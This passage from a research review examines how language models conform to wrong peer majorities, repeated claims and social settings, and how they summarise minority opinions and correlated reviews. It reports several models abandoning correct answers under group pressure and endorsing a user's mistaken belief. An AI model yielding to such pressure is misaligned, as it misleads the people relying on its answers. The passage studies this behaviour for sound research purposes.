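| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

On average, adding one correct peer to a unanimously wrong group made no significant difference to conformity. Five of the twelve models conformed more with one dissenter than with none, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose by 9.6 points. The four largest models conformed less, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The break in unanimity itself seemed to matter to Asch's subjects, but these models responded mainly to the balance of votes. The smaller ones kept giving the wrong answer until the two sides were nearly equal.

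Soffer and colleagues describe this as a rule of abandoning the wrong answer once it is outnumbered. The table shows a slightly more gradual shift. With three correct peers, the wrong answer still led 4–3, but the rate had already fallen by almost half in the small and medium models. If the model's own correct reading counts as a vote, the two sides were tied 4–4.

Zhu and colleagues found that a dissenter can reduce conformity even when the dissenter is also wrong. When one peer in an otherwise unanimous group gave a different wrong answer, conformity fell clearly in Gemma2 and Llama3, and less in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with. Vote counting doesn't easily explain this, because the dissenter adds no vote for the right answer. The disagreement may show that the peers are fallible, or it may interrupt a string of identical answers, which matters if models respond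 to repetition itself. Adding a second wrong answer also weakened the effect of a single user's mistaken belief. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then endorsed the user's error 12.4% of the time, down from 25.2%.

BenchForm seems to contain an exception. Weng and colleagues report that Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers broke with the majority, and suggest that a lone dissenter can increase conformity. They attribute these figures to the Trust condition, but the model's result with a unanimous group was 30.5% in that condition and 30.0% in the Doubt condition. If the figures come from the Doubt condition, the dissenter had been right in the earlier rounds and was now wrong, so it would be no surprise that the model listened to the one peer with a good record. In the Trust condition, the dissenter had been wrong in the earlier rounds and was now right. In both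 conditions the dissenter's reputation changes along with the group's unanimity, so the exception is weak evidence about the effect of dissent alone.

### A dissenter from another group

In their main experiment, Soffer and colleagues gave the model and its peers group labels. The groups were either Blue and Green (with no further explanation), AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. The majority was always wrong. Without labels, the models adopted its answer 13.3% of the time. The table gives the averages over the three kinds of label.

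| Majority | No dissenter | Correct dissenter from the model's own group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The models followed their own group somewhat more than they followed unlabelled peers, and they followed the other group much less. A correct dissenter from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the majority shared the model's label, a dissenter from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. When the majority came from the other group, a dissenter with the model's label reduced conformity slightly.

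The rise to 21.4% is hard to justify as a use of evidence. A peer who switches from the wrong answer to the right one should make the right answer more likely, or at least no less likely, unless there is reason to expect the other group to be usually wrong. The labels Blue and Green give no such reason, yet they produced the largest rise, from 16.4% to 22.5%. Since only the labels changed, this is closer to the normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard described than to a careless count of votes. It doesn't establish that the models have a social motive, because they may have learned from human writing that people trust insiders.

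In the version with humans and AI assistants, the models sided with a group of AIs more often when one human dissented with the right answer (20.0%) than when the AIs were unanimous (17.4%). Labelling the majority as human had no significant effect, perhaps because the models already assumed that unlabelled participants in a study were people.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Conformity to an unlabelled majority fell to 6.7%, and a dissenter from the other group no longer increased the pull of the model's own group. Labels that suggested reliability had a stronger effect on answers given without reasoning. When the model and the wrong majority both had a safety credential, such as "safety-aligned", conformity was 23.5%, and a correct dissenter without the credential raised it to 35.8%. A model might reasonably trust a certified system more, but that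 doesn't explain why a correct answer from an uncertified one should increase conformity to the wrong majority.

### The same model in different prompts

The results of these tests differ far more than the sizes of their majorities can explain. In Qu and colleagues' test, six wrong peers made Qwen2.5-7B abandon 95.5% of its correct answers. In Soffer and colleagues' test, seven unlabelled wrong peers moved the same model to their answer in at most 16.9% of trials on average. They moved it in no more than 40% of trials on MMLU-Pro, which both teams used. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 79.6% in the first test and at most 16.9% in the second.

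Much of this difference probably comes from the wording of the prompts. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in view and told it that it could keep or change that answer, which may suggest that something was wrong with it. Soffer and colleagues asked the question in a new conversation and told the model to be "precise and confident". They also used different questions, including some very easy ones. A conformity rate from one experiment therefore can't predict how the same model will respond to another prompt, even with an almost identical majority. Comparisons within one experiment, such as two wrong peers against three, are safer.

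### Judges from 2026

The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested a simpler kind of majority on five current models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model judged which of two responses to a question was better. They then added a sentence claiming that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse response, and measured how many more verdicts changed than when the model saw the same prompt twice. They called a model biased if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this excess was above five percentage points.

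None of the five models met that standard. Qwen3.8-27B showed an excess of 6 in 100, but the estimate was too imprecise to count as a bias. The models wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and in one printed example Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claimed majority, writing that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy".

The same test gave very different results for *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Five of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were biased toward the claimed majority, and all eight responded more strongly to a claim of 90% than to one of 60%. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, more than four times as many as Qwen3.8-27B, the model they are built on. This may be because they answer without writing an explanation, but the additional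 training and the different form of the request could also have contributed.

The claimed majority always favoured the worse response, so the test doesn't show how these models handle a majority that is right. An unsourced percentage is also weak evidence, so a sensible judge has little reason to act on it.

Several complete assessments are harder to dismiss than a reported vote count. Most of the recent models in Xie and colleagues' experiment moved toward the three generic reviews, so recent models can resist a vote count and still shift toward an opinion that appears in several separate texts.

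## Are models moved by agreement among sources or by repetition of an answer?

Small models respond to both agreement among sources and repetition of an answer, and a repeated wrong answer has most of its effect even when it isn't attributed to anyone. When Hu and Qu removed the peers from a conformity prompt and kept only the repeated answer, six small models still abandoned two thirds of their correct answers. Other experiments keep the evidence the same, change only the social setting, and find that this also affects the models' answers. An aggregator therefore risks counting one piece of evidence several times. Some models do this, but a few recent ones avoid it if the prompt explains how the sources are related.

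### Deleting the speakers

A prompt in which six peers choose option B also contains the answer B six times. A model that switches to B may be deferring to the six peers, or it may be reacting to the repeated words "The answer is B". Most conformity experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because each added peer also adds another copy of the answer.

Hu and Qu separated the effect of agreement among sources from that of repetition by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice. First, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option and noted the wrong option it rated most likely. They then showed the model its first answer and six lines that all stated this wrong option, and asked again. Only the apparent source of the lines varied. In the version with no speaker, each line was "The answer is B". Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people, to named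 people talking casually ("Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B") or to a panel of expert professors. In a parallel set of runs, all six lines stated the correct option.

| Apparent source | Correct answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Correct answers abandoned when the lines were right | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 66.5% | 25.7% | 63.1% |
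| Numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% | 55.5% |
| Named people | 66.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 15.7% | 78.4% |

The plain request to double-check described earlier made the same models abandon only 10.3% of their correct answers, so the six lines had a large effect even when they were attributed to no one. Attributing the lines to numbered people made them less persuasive on average, though Llama-3.1-8B followed numbered people more often than unattributed lines (77.8% against 68.6%). Qwen2.5-7B followed them much less often (60.9% against 91.8%). The expert panel was more persuasive than the unattributed lines in all six models, by between 1.6 and 29.7 points. Most of this advantage came from the sentence introducing a panel of professors, since the word "Expert" in front of each line added only about two points on questions where the model had some doubt.

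The third column of the table shows that models abandoned a correct answer 25.7% of the time even when six unattributed lines confirmed it, perhaps because a repeated question suggests that something was wrong. Part of the 66.5% therefore reflects instability rather than attraction to the stated answer. Subtracting one column from the other isolates the effect of the lines' content, which is 41 percentage points with no speaker, 33 with numbered people, 51 with named people and 64 with experts. By this stricter measure, speakers matter more than Hu and Qu's main comparison suggests, but the bare answer still has nearly two thirds of the effect of the expert panel.

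Gemma-2-9B's results don't fit any simple explanation. It abandoned 42.0% of its correct answers when all six unattributed lines were wrong, but 57.9% when only three were.

Several controls tested whether the format caused the effect. The harmful revision rate hardly changed when each of the six lines was worded differently (65.9%) or when the lines stated a randomly chosen wrong option (60.7%). It fell to 15.2% when they stated an option that didn't exist, such as E in a list that ended at D. The effect therefore depends on the lines stating an available option, but not on identical wording.

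Hu and Qu also hid the options and let Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer freely. Unattributed lines then produced a rate of 75.4%, but a plain request to double-check already produced 48.9% in this setting. The expert panel raised the rate only 2.1 points above that for unattributed lines.

The wrong answer was just as persuasive when it seemed to come from a corrupted log (67.7%) as when it was unattributed, and more persuasive when it seemed to come from a retrieved reference (80.4%). This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on models attributing the lines to the user who wrote the prompt. Hu and Qu infer that models treat the lines as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational. If so, the models use evidence poorly. In a separate test of two models, calling the lines an "unrelated random string" reduced harmful revision only from 97.0% to 52.0%, though a careful reader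 would have given such text no weight.

All six models are open, have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. The questions were mostly multiple choice. The inserted lines gave no reasons, but real reviews do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to meta-reviews.

### One line repeated, or several speakers?

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version repeated an unattributed line, while the other attributed each line to a different named speaker. The table shows the harmful revision rates.

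| Version | One wrong line | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

At every count, the repeated line was more persuasive than the same number of speakers. But repetition can't be the reason, since for these two models the effect was largest when the line appeared once and shrank with every further copy. These figures don't support Hu and Qu's working hypothesis that repeated statements add up as if they were independent evidence. A second speaker added 16 points, but there was no clear gain after that.

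The effect of additional copies is clearer when the model has no answer of its own. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, in short news reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
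|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets but not to repetition within one outlet, while phi4 responded to both. Neither model treated identical wording as a sign that the outlets had copied a single story. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to doing so, since it accepted differently worded reports significantly more often than identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so extra copies could hardly change its answers.

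It is reasonable to believe several sources that agree when there is nothing else to go on, but repeated copies of one source should not count as independent support. Models can give such repetition too much weight when they read longer texts. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web documents on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and gave models documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of one document changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer in 69.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for distinct documents. DeepSeek-R1-8B, Qwen3-32B and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model showed the same pattern, with gaps of 6 to 12 points.

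Paraphrases eventually changed more answers in Naphade's results, but new evidence may change them faster. When an answer did change, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, depending on the model.

In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) divided the same content into different numbers of records. Splitting one source's content into several records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points across the models they tested, and wrongly merging separate records reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which tested 13 models, found that repeating a claim from a source with low credibility can make a model prefer that claim to one from a more credible source.

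### Changing only the social setting

None of these experiments gives the model a reason to please anyone. Bito et al. gave it one, using a question that has no correct answer. The prompt describes a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It tells the model which fruit it privately prefers and that several colleagues prefer the other one. The conformity rate is the share of votes the model casts for the fruit its colleagues prefer.

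One sentence then changes the social setting. The ballot is either secret or visible to everyone, the vote either counts in the model's performance review or doesn't, and the colleagues are either regular teammates or strangers. A separate manipulation changes what the colleagues know, because they either have or haven't inspected the room's wall colour and lighting.

Making the ballot public increased conformity in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but not in GPT-5.1 or Llama 3.1 8B. The performance review increased it in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, with a large rise for GPT-5.1. Colleagues who had inspected the room also had more influence on the same models. Bito and colleagues state only one rate in their text, 100% for Llama 3.1 70B on a public ballot, so the sizes of the social and informational effects are hard to compare.

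Making the ballot public instead of secret gives the model no information about the fruit, so the effect of the change fits Deutsch and Gerard's definition of normative influence. The effect doesn't require a wish to be liked, because the prompt casts the model as an employee and the model may be predicting how an employee would vote. Giving way to colleagues over fruit is also reasonable. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, which makes repeated outputs nearly identical. The results therefore depend on a small number of prompts, and different wording might change them.

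Soffer and colleagues provide a useful check because their questions had correct answers. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, models adopted it 16.4% of the time if the peers shared the model's arbitrary colour label and 4.2% of the time if they had the other colour, even though the peers' answers were identical in both cases. In the human experiment that inspired this test, people followed their own group 58% of the time and the other group 8% of the time. Models also responded to group membership, but much less strongly.

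### The cascade experiment

An information cascade begins when people copy earlier choices because those choices outweigh their own evidence. Economists study cascades with a laboratory game. Zhong and colleagues adapted this game in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* for the test of private clues and advisers' decisions described earlier. The finding that nine models overweighted their advisers comes from only one of the test's three scenarios.

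| Scenario | Reliability of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on advisers | Own clue followed when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

A weight of 1 is correct. In the medical and investment scenarios, the models gave their advisers too little weight, which is the opposite of conformity. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models normally weigh evidence cautiously but shift to relying on the group in a "normative-like" way when uncertainty is high.

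The advisers' weights in all three scenarios fit the alternative explanation mentioned earlier, that the models misjudged reliability. One adviser's opinion multiplied the odds by 1.37 in the legal scenario, where the evidence justified a factor of 1.22. The factor was 1.58 in the medical scenario and 1.82 in the investment one, where the evidence justified 2.00 and 2.33. The models gave more weight to more reliable advisers, but the differences were too small, as if they treated every adviser as roughly average. That would make them overweight poor advisers and underweight good ones.

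This doesn't explain why the models gave more weight to advisers than to their own clue in the legal scenario, when both were right 55% of the time. They may have treated a legal expert's opinion as worth more than a single detail of the case, despite the stated reliability. The subject changed along with the reliability, so the legal setting could also be responsible. Running each scenario at all three reliability levels would separate the two effects. Advisers labelled as human and as AI received almost identical weights, so there was no sign of group loyalty in this experiment.

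### Evidence from inside the models

If social and informational influence work differently, they might change a model's internal activity in different ways. Bito and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B by recording its internal state just before it voted. They subtracted the state for a secret ballot from the state for a public one to get a direction for social influence. They then calculated a direction for informational influence and compared the two at each layer. The directions differed up to about layer 25, with a cosine similarity below zero, but became much more alike in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output.

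Bito and colleagues describe this analysis as ongoing, and it needs a further control. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about wall colour and lighting, so early layers could differ just because the words do. Testing several rewordings of each condition would show whether the directions depend on the kind of influence or on the vocabulary.

*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pressure from a single user and pressure from a group shifted the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B in similar directions. This doesn't contradict Bito and colleagues, because both pressures are social and neither was compared with plain information.

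Changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its answer changes provides more informative evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked twelve models to check a proposed answer, and separately to solve the problem with that answer in view. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. Altering Llama's internal signal for the check's result barely changed its final answer, although a similar alteration affected Gemma. So a stated answer can influence a model without passing the model's own check, which may be why Hu and Qu's bare lines worked so well.

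### Can the findings be reconciled?

The behavioural results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. A label such as "Person 1" attributes a line to a speaker but gives no reason to fear disagreeing with that speaker, so Hu and Qu's result for numbered people is not evidence against normative influence. Bito and colleagues do give such a reason, but their question has no correct answer, so their results can't show how often social pressure overrides good evidence. An experiment could combine the two designs by asking factual questions, with and without speaker labels, on public and secret ballots.

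The informational effect probably matters more for an aggregator. A meta-review prompt contains several texts that may repeat the same claim, but it doesn't usually mention a performance review or future work with the reviewers.

### When reviews repeat one another

Reviews of the same paper have recently become more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the criticisms in each review and match those that identified the same problem. At ICLR, the average overlap between two reviews of a paper, measured as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added an average of 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. Two reviews that a detector flagged as machine-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

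Assessments can overlap without being redundant. Two reviewers who separately find the same gap in a proof provide better evidence than one, but two who copied the objection from the same chatbot may not. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that an aggregator can't distinguish these cases from the reports alone. Suppose two reviewers, each right 70% of the time, recommend accepting a paper that initially had a 50% chance of deserving it. That chance rises to 84% if they judged independently, but only to 70% if one copied the other. No fixed rule that uses only the two recommendations can give both answers.

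The aggregator therefore needs both to know where the reviews came from and to use that knowledge properly. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports were reprints from one source, Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the false claims to accepting none. When given only one report, it had accepted 64% of the claims, so it was doing more than counting the three copies as one. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure in medicine, where models can recognize that two reports describe the same trial and still credit the later one as independent support.

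Some current models discount correlated reports almost perfectly when the prompt states the correlation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, each report right 65% of the time, and stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted them at 1.70, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.64, and GPT-6 Luna at 0.67. When the three reports were fully dependent, and so worth exactly one report, Haiku still weighted them at 2.91.

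Telling models to count each source only once is not a safe remedy. The instruction improved Haiku's estimates when the reports were fully dependent, but worsened them when the reports' errors were independent. Opus and Sol also did worse in the independent case, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

Real reviews don't come with a stated correlation, and comparing their texts would catch only the obvious duplicates. The detector that Metales and colleagues tested linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of 600 versions that language models had rewritten. It would probably also miss reviews that each reworded the same chatbot's objections, so a conference that wanted to prevent double counting would have to ask reviewers how they wrote their reviews.

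## Do summaries of many opinions leave out the minority?

Summaries written by language models reflect unusual opinions less well than common ones, as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found for all 18 models it tested. It is much less clear that minorities get less space than their numbers warrant. Some older models seem to do the opposite, describing opinion as more evenly split than it is.

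### What counts as a fair summary

If 80 of 100 residents support a new bus lane and 20 oppose it, a summary of their comments should report what they think, since there is no correct verdict to reach. The usual standard is proportional representation, so about a fifth of the opinions in the summary should be against the lane. The summary would overstate the majority if it left out the objections and understate it if it gave both sides equal space. *Less Is More?* (2025) applied this standard by asking people which of two summaries came closer to the ratio of positive to negative opinions in the original reviews.

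The answer is different under other standards. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) compares the share of each side's distinct opinions that a summary mentions. If the 80 supporters make six distinct points between them and the 20 opponents also make six, a fair summary includes the same number from each side. Repeating a point doesn't give it more space, which is useful when many comments copy the same template.

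*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes *justified representation*, a standard from the theory of voting. If a summary has room for k positions, any group that holds similar views and makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its position included. This standard guarantees the 20 opponents of the bus lane a place in a summary with room for five positions, but not in one with room for four, where the threshold is 25.

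Summaries of government consultations may need yet another standard. US agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule (*DOCKET*, 2026), so a summary for an agency should include a serious legal objection even if only one person raised it.

### Film reviews and the critics' score

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether summaries match the balance of opinion in their inputs. They used 9,095 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of about 27 critics' reviews per film and a short summary by the site's staff. They scored each summary with a separate model trained to rate the sentiment of a text, then compared the score with the share of the film's reviews that were favourable.

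GPT-4's summaries had an R² of 0.81, meaning that a straight line relating the two quantities accounts for 81% of the variation. The human summaries had an R² of 0.70. The next best model, Flan-T5-XL, had 0.61, and the worst, AceSum, had 0.16. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because its summaries were about four times as long as the human ones, which gave the sentiment model more text to analyze.

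Summaries can have a high R² and still get the proportions wrong. The table illustrates this with three invented summarizers, with the sentiment of their summaries scored from 0 to 100.

| Favourable reviews | Proportional | Exaggerates the majority | Responds weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 35 |
| 40% | 40 | 31 | 45 |
| 60% | 60 | 69 | 55 |
| 80% | 80 | 94 | 65 |

All three summarizers have an R² of at least 0.99 because their scores rise almost in a straight line with the share of favourable reviews. We need the slope of the line to tell them apart. It is 1 for the proportional summarizer, about 1.5 for the one that exaggerates and 0.5 for the one that responds weakly.

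DeYoung and colleagues tested this response more directly. For films with mixed reviews, they deleted 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the favourable reviews, asking for a new summary each time, and then did the same with the unfavourable reviews. GPT-4's R² fell to 0.46, and the model dropped from first to ninth of 15. Flan-T5-XL's R² fell only to 0.55. The models generally had slopes below 1, while the human summaries of the original reviews had a slope of about 1.

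DeYoung and colleagues consider memorization of the original summaries as one possible explanation. This would fit GPT-4's large drop, since its prompt named the film and the model could have memorized how critics received it. That would help with the real reviews but hurt once the experimenters had deleted half of them. The original 0.81 may therefore overstate how well GPT-4 combined the reviews in its prompt.

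A summary that responds too weakly to the balance of opinion has a different problem from conformity. If 80% of the reviews are favourable and the summary reads as mixed, it gives the minority too much weight. Telling the model to pay more attention to dissenters would make this worse, although it might help a model that exaggerates the majority.

The two failures can also occur together. DeYoung and colleagues observed that the models tended to jump between low and high sentiment and missed smaller shifts. A model that always reported the majority's view in moderate terms would behave like this. Its summaries would stay the same if favourable opinions rose from 60% to 90%, but would switch abruptly if the majority changed sides. To identify conformity, we would need to know whether the jumps happen near 50%.

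The sentiment of the summaries also varied with the order of the reviews, which should make no difference to the critics' consensus. DeYoung and colleagues tested this by shuffling the reviews of each film 100 times (ten times for GPT-4, on 100 films). The deliberation study found no consistent effect of position when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized 500 or 1,000 comments.

### Why counting trials can give the wrong answer

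DeYoung and colleagues ran the same tests on about 2,600 medical reviews from Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of clinical trials. Unlike film reviews, trials of a treatment address a question with a correct answer. The target is again a weighted mean, but more precise trials get more weight, and the majority of trials can be misleading. Suppose four equally precise trials each find a benefit of 1.5 standard errors. None is statistically significant alone (p = 0.13), but the combined benefit is 3 standard errors, which is significant (p = 0.003). An aggregator that counted each nonsignificant trial as a vote for no effect would miss this benefit.

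A classifier judged whether each summary reported a significant effect, and DeYoung and colleagues checked this against the combined statistical result. GPT-4's summaries had an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the human summaries, using a version of F1 that weights both outcomes equally. GPT-4's accuracy was slightly lower, at 64.0% compared with 68.6%. But only about a third of the reviews had found a significant effect, so always reporting "no effect" would give an accuracy of 65% to 69%. If expert summaries do no better than that, the classifier is probably too crude to rank good summarizers.

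DeYoung and colleagues took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials until the combined result should have reversed. GPT-4's F1 fell to 0.51 and its accuracy to 53%, close to chance.

They also proposed generating several summaries and keeping the one closest to an estimated target. On film reviews, this raised the R² of PRIMERA, a model built for summarizing several documents, from 0.61 to 0.75, but it hardly changed GPT-4's. For trials, they estimated the target from a majority vote of the individual findings, so this method would repeat the error in the four-trial example.

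### 3,000 opinions on public questions

The deliberation study recruited 300 people in the United States for each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees or how AI had changed their lives. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a machine-written summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

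A small model trained on these judgments predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at about 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. The small model then scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's average over the four qualities.

| Developer | Average scores |
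|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini 0.622, GPT-5 0.617, GPT-4o-mini 0.571 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 0.615, Claude Opus 4 0.614 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.605, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.594 |
| xAI | Grok 4 0.594 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 with reasoning 0.580, without reasoning 0.576 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3) | 32B 0.609, 235B 0.593, 14B 0.584, 1.7B 0.583, 4B 0.575, 8B 0.575, 30B 0.571, 0.6B 0.550 |

The scores improved as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. We can't learn much about minorities from this, because the scores are averages that count every person equally. If a summary scored 0.65 with 90% of people and 0.30 with the other 10%, its average would still be 0.615, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's.

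In a separate test, 1,000 new participants per question gave an opinion on tariffs or AI and said whether they thought it differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Under the study's rating conversion, 0.08 is roughly two thirds of a point on a five-point scale, which is noticeable but far from leaving these people out. The study attributes the larger gap on tariffs to the small number of minority responses, which makes them easier for a model to miss.

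People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the study also used software to find opinions whose wording and content were unlike the others. Across all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, these outliers scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 lower for randomly chosen opinions. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, including the stronger ones. But an outlier may be an odd or off-topic comment that a good summary might reasonably skip. The two tests also define a minority differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap widens from 300 opinions to 1,000.

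If 10% of people hold a view and a perfectly proportional summary gives it a tenth of the text, those people will probably still feel less well represented than the other 90%. So to show that the models understate minority views, a study would have to compare each view's share of the text with the share of people who hold it.

Letting people criticize a draft summary may help dissenters. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement for a group and revises it after members criticize it. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the revised statements included minority critiques. However, the system is designed to find common ground, so a statement that includes a minority critique may not give it a proportional share of the text.

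### Proportions in other summaries

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, gave models sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly balanced and the rest were split 75–25 either way. One measure classified 66.67% of the tweet summaries by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B as unfair. Exactly two thirds of the sets were skewed, so the summaries probably looked about evenly balanced whatever the input was, and were rated fair for the balanced sets and unfair for the skewed ones. That would be another case of models responding weakly to the proportions in their input, although the measure may be too coarse to detect a 75–25 split.

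Giving the models the true counts of the opinions worked best. Asking them to count the opinions themselves before writing had mixed results, and helped most clearly in larger models that were also told to be fair or to reason step by step.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, had five models combine critics' film reviews into a summary. They also tried first extracting each critic's opinion on aspects such as plot and pacing, merging these opinions with a formula, and giving the model only the merged opinions. GPT-4.1 rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on how clearly they showed disagreement (contrast) and how accurately they reflected how common each opinion was (prevalence).

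| Model | Contrast | Prevalence | Contrast after merging | Prevalence after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 6.83 | 5.35 | 6.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.67 | 6.53 | 6.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.87 | 6.75 | 6.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.52 | 6.77 | 6.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.18 | 1.31 | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Merging greatly helped the two Llama models, which often flattened disagreement or produced unusable text, but it made GPT-5's summaries worse on both measures. Aghaebe and colleagues present merging as an alternative to majority voting, but their formula selects the set of opinions with the smallest total distance from the critics' opinions. If each aspect is either good or bad and the distances are added up, this set matches the majority's opinion on each aspect, with a mixed verdict only for ties. The Llama models' improvement may therefore come mostly from a shorter and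 cleaner input.

A summary can also be lopsided when there is no majority. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal amounts of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news. Centrist content made up 4% to 22% of the summaries, rather than the third expected in a balanced summary. Gemma-3 27B's output was 66% right-leaning, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. If most of the articles had been right-leaning, Gemma's skew would have looked like conformity to the majority.

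### Opinions that never reach the model

Systems that summarize thousands of reviews usually retrieve a few and pass only those to the model. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) showed that this selection can distort the balance of opinion before the model writes anything. They used hotel reviews, car reviews and posts from Amazon's seller forums, each labeled from −30 (very negative) to +30 (very positive). They measured how far, on average, opinions in the retrieved texts would have to move along this scale to match the mix in the whole collection.

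For hotels, ordinary retrieval was off by 13.6 points. Thakur and colleagues attribute such errors to a preference for the dominant opinion, but only 40% of the retrieved texts were about the right hotel, and removing the rest eliminated nearly half the error. Choosing reviews to match the overall distribution reduced the error to 2.8 points, and also searching for missing opinions reduced it to 1.5.

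The effect on the finished answers was smaller. Five language models judged answers based on five matched reviews against answers based on ordinary retrieval. They preferred the matched version for 51 questions and the ordinary one for 8, and the other 97 were ties. When the judges considered how common each view was, matching the distribution had an advantage of 8 percentage points over a method that only sought variety. The advantage almost disappeared when they only checked whether every view appeared.

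## Does reading the reviews one at a time reduce conformity?

There is no good evidence that reading the reviews one at a time reduces conformity. Chen and colleagues argue that a model follows the majority too readily when it reads all the reviews in one prompt, and they report a higher κ for a method that reads them in sequence. But their method also makes several other changes, and without those, sequential reading made little difference to how well the meta-reviews matched human ones. Experiments on other tasks also show a drawback of sequential reading, since the verdict can depend on which assessment the model reads first or last.

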